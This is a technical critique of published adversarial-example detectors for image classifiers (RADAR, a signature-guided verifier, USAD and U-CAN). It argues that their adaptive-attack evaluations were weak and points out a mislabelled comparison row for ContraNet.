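### Why RADAR's attack was probably too weak

The share of successful attacks fell from 0.8% to 0.2% as the budget grew, which would not happen in a full search. Robust accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, but the same experiments suggest a larger rise. Across all budgets, the success rate of Orthogonal PGD reached 17% on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and it generally fell as ε increased. At 16/255, it was at most 5% against every detector. If the 17% came from a smaller budget, as that trend implies, one detector's robust accuracy rose by at least 12 points when the budget increased to 16/255.

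Lapid and colleagues interpret the trend as better detection of larger perturbations. An attack that uses its whole budget does give a detector more to detect, but an attacker does not have to use the whole budget. One who finds that small changes work better can make them at any ε.

The step size may be part of the cause. Lapid and colleagues state only one, 0.03, which is nearly the whole budget when ε is 8/255 and three times the budget when ε is 0.01. If they used it at 0.01 with steps of fixed length, clipping confined each pixel value to the two ends of its allowed range, and the 99.2% comes from a very crude search. If they used a smaller step at 0.01 but kept 0.03 at 8/255, the finer search could itself explain why the attack did better with the smaller budget. They had compared step sizes by how well the detector trained, and 0.05 did slightly better, but they chose 0.03 because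 they wanted to detect attacks that people can't notice. The step size mainly affects how well an attack searches, though, and it is ε that limits how visible the attack can be.

Plain PGD, which ignores the detector, provides stronger evidence because it found successful images on ImageNet that the adaptive attack, Orthogonal PGD, missed. The retrained ResNet-18 detector had an AUC of 0.95 against plain PGD and 1.00 against Orthogonal PGD. Lapid and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the whole system, disregarding the classifier's label whenever the detector raised an alarm. With the ResNet-18 detector, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 61.1% under plain PGD but only to 68.6% under Orthogonal PGD. With the ResNet-34 detector, it fell from 72.2% to 68.2% under plain PGD and hardly changed under Orthogonal PGD.

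Before retraining, the attacker's loss dropped to zero within a few steps. Afterwards it levelled off almost at once, at values orders of magnitude higher, which Lapid and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But a detector whose output has saturated would produce the same curve, because its gradient would be too small to guide the attack. Each RADAR detector ends in a sigmoid, which maps any score to the range from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Attacking the raw score before the sigmoid would be an easy way to check whether saturation explains the curve.

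The retrained detectors may be detecting the particular noise that Orthogonal PGD leaves with these settings, which would explain all of these results. That noise would be fainter at small budgets, and plain PGD would leave a somewhat different kind. The detectors also resisted Selective PGD and attacks made on classifiers other than their own, with most AUCs at 0.99 or more. But those attacks used the same budget and, judging by the stated settings, the same step size and number of steps, so their noise may have been similar.

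### What RADAR's result would imply

The theorem by Tramèr, which converts a robust detector into a robust classifier at half the budget, gives another reason for doubt. At ε = 16/255 and an FPR of 5%, the success rate against the ResNet-50 detector on CIFAR-10 rounded to zero. The classifier labelled 93.43% of clean images correctly. Subtracting the false positives gives

93.43% − 5% − 0% ≈ 88%,

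so a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 88% at 8/255 would have to exist. The best one on RobustBench has 73.71%, and the rough estimate for people at that budget was 90%.

Lapid and colleagues argue that RADAR avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Adversarial training normally lowers a classifier's clean accuracy because one network has to learn both to recognise objects and to resist attacks. RADAR uses separate networks for these tasks, so the classifier keeps its accuracy and the detector makes only a binary decision. The design is sensible, and the theorem does not rule out the result, since the implied classifier would take far too long to run.

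But separating the jobs does not supply more data, and Tramèr considers the lack of data the main obstacle to robustness. The record classifier needed 300 million synthetic images. Lapid and colleagues set aside 30% of the training images for validation, which leaves 35,000 on CIFAR-10. A weak attack is a likelier explanation for their result than a detector that generalises so much better from so little data, because the attack failed checks. A new test could reuse the adversarial images that succeeded at ε = 0.01 in the evaluation at 8/255, then attack the raw score with steps of 1/255 and several restarts.

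### The row labelled "ContraNet"

RADAR's comparison table lists ContraNet with a robust accuracy of 89.8% under Orthogonal PGD at 8/255 and an FPR of 5%. All four Orthogonal PGD figures in that row match the published results for ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier, which the row's label does not mention. ContraNet with an ordinary classifier scored 38.1% in the same setting.

The mistake understates RADAR's lead over ContraNet, because RADAR's own classifiers had no adversarial training. The lead at this setting appears to be 10 points, but it would be almost 62 against the matching version of ContraNet. The attacker's goals also differ between the rows, and the weaknesses in RADAR's test apply to either comparison. The label could also lead readers who take ContraNet's score from this table to credit the detector with robustness that comes largely from pairing it with a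 different classifier.

The comparison table in RADAR's 2024 preprint omits BEYOND. Lapid and colleagues describe BEYOND there as one of several detectors without results under Selective or Orthogonal PGD, although He and colleagues had included an Orthogonal PGD table in their 2022 preprint. Lapid and colleagues published a version of the RADAR paper in the journal *Mathematics* in November 2024. Anyone who cites the comparison from either version should check the ContraNet row against the original results.

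### Signature-guided verification: a second opinion on the label

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also train on adaptive attacks, but their second network, the verifier, has a harder task than RADAR's detector. It has to recover the image's correct label instead of only deciding whether someone has altered the image. The detector's score for an input x is

g(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the label f(x)).

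If the classifier labels an image "horse" and the verifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. The detector rejects the image if the score exceeds the threshold for horses.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far look for an image x′ within 8/255 of the original that minimises

L(f, x′, t) − L(v, x′, y) + 0.05 · G(x′, t),

where v is the verifier, y the correct label and t the attacker's target. Lowering the first term makes the classifier answer t, and lowering the second makes the verifier lose the correct label. G measures how far the classifier's internal activations are from a "signature" of clean images of class t, built from up to 256 activations that best separate those images from attacks aimed at t. The verifier then learns to label x′ correctly. It also learns to match the classifier's outputs on clean images,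 which protects its clean accuracy. The signatures play no part once training is over.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and verifier together for 80 steps at 8/255. They used PGD; APGD, which adjusts its own step size; and a third attack that starts from AutoAttack's images and refines them against the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted between 57.1% and 57.5% of the images that had fooled the classifier, depending on the attack. It accepted about 56% to 57% on the house numbers and 51% on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs.

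The detector misses more than half of all attacks, but simpler detectors did much worse when the attacks targeted their scores. Four of them, based on the classifier's confidence or internal features, accepted at least 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The result also easily passes the half-budget check, because it implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 30% at 4/255, far below what the best classifiers achieve.

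The three attacks give similar results, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because each uses 80 steps of gradient search against the same score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report restarts or longer runs, which could raise the success rate of all three.

In one CIFAR-10 run, removing the adaptive attacks from the verifier's training raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%. Removing only the signatures improved detection, lowering the share of accepted attacks from 57.2% to 51.1% on average. The signatures raised the verifier's accuracy on clean images, but its robustness comes from adversarial training, which RADAR also uses.

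At 8/255, however, RADAR missed 0.2% of attacks and the verifier missed more than half. Their tasks may account for much of this difference. A network that only classifies images as attacked or clean can do well by recognising the noise of one attack. The verifier can't succeed that way because it has to identify what the picture shows underneath the noise, which makes its lower score more believable.

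The verifier accepted 95.6% of Carlini–Wagner-style attacks with an L2 limit of 3.0 on CIFAR-10. These attacks differ from the L∞ attacks in size as well as norm, because 3.0 is 1.7 times the greatest L2 length that an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. On STL-10 the verifier accepted only 37.6% of the L2 attacks, a lower rate than for the L∞ attacks. STL-10 images are normally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept that size, an L2 limit of 3.0 is a smaller budget than the L∞ limit on STL-10 and a larger one on CIFAR-10, which would explain why the verifier accepted L2 attacks more often than L∞ attacks only on CIFAR-10.

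### USAD: judging a batch

*USAD* (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. It does not decide whether a particular image is an attack. Its designers present it as a monitor that can trigger closer inspection and expect operators to use it alongside single-image detectors.

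The comparison uses the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. For a set of images Z, the spread is

V(Z) = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of images in Z),

and the variance discrepancy between the reference set X and the batch Y is

VD = (V(X) − V(Y))².

If the average similarity is 0.6 between pairs of clean images and 0.8 between pairs in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.2, and VD is 0.04. For the second measure, PCD, USAD adds slight random noise to each image 200 times, records how the image's features vary, and compares these patterns of variation between the batch and the reference set. It then combines the two measures, with weights that account for their correlation on clean images.

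To set a threshold, USAD pools the two sets, divides them at random 100 times and computes the combined measure for each division. It raises an alarm if the measure for the original two sets exceeds the 95th percentile of these 100 values. At most 5% of clean batches then raise an alarm, if clean inputs resemble the reference set. A harmless change, such as a new camera, could also cause an alarm.

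USAD's designers ran a separate adaptive attack on each measure, at ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10. When every image in a batch was attacked, the shares of batches detected were as follows.

| Measure under attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| USAD (both) | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

These figures are not comparable with robust accuracy for single images. Suppose a single-image detector rejected a batch of ten whenever any one image failed its test. If its decisions were independent, it would need to catch only about 16% of attacks per image, at an FPR of 0.5% per image, to match USAD's result on ten images.

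USAD's designers also ran a short attack, with five steps of ε/5 each. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the budget only if every step goes the same way. This leaves almost no opportunity to correct earlier steps, which is most of what an adaptive attack with two goals needs to do. The designers conclude that larger batches defeat adaptive attacks. This holds as long as some measurable difference remains, because a larger sample makes a small difference easier to detect. A better attack might remove the difference in spread and in response to noise, and then larger batches would not help.

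An attacker can also make detection harder by mixing attacked images with ordinary users' images. In batches of 50, USAD detected plain PGD, which isn't designed to evade it, 90% of the time with 20 attacked images but only 35% of the time with ten. VD alone did better on these diluted batches, at 78% with ten attacked images, but it was the most vulnerable to the adaptive attack.

### U-CAN: no adaptive test yet

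Mizrahi and colleagues, who include two of RADAR's designers, train U-CAN on clean images only. They attach a small network to each of several layers of a frozen classifier. Each network compresses its layer's features and learns to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. Altered images should then stand out because they lie farther from the class centres. The final decision comes from an existing detector that uses these features, such as Deep k-Nearest Neighbours (DkNN), which compares an input with stored clean images, or Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), which uses classifiers at several layers.

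Mizrahi and colleagues used four standard attacks at perturbation sizes of 8/255 and 16/255 on three datasets and three kinds of classifier. At 8/255, U-CAN with DkNN had an average F1 score of 91.7% against PGD and 83.6% against AutoAttack, compared with 86.4% and 78.7% for DkNN alone. U-CAN with DNR scored 95.1% and 85.8%.

An F1 score leaves the false-positive rate open. If half the test images are attacks, as the many scores near 66.7% in the results suggest, then

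F1 = 2 · TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR).

A score of 83.6% could come from a detector that catches 72% of attacks and rejects no clean images, or from one that catches every attack and rejects 39% of clean images. On CIFAR-10 with one of the classifiers, U-CAN with DkNN scored 64.5% against AutoAttack at 16/255, slightly below the 66.7% that a detector would score by rejecting every image.

Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold with the highest F1 score separately for each attack, classifier and dataset, so the scores are higher than they would be with a threshold fixed on clean images.

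U-CAN would be easy to attack adaptively, because its added networks consist of a convolution, an average and a rescaling, all of which pass gradients back to the image. The attacker could move the refined features at every layer towards those of a clean image from the target class, an approach that has already worked against Trapdoor. DkNN offers little protection by itself, since He and colleagues list it among the detectors that adaptive attacks can bypass.
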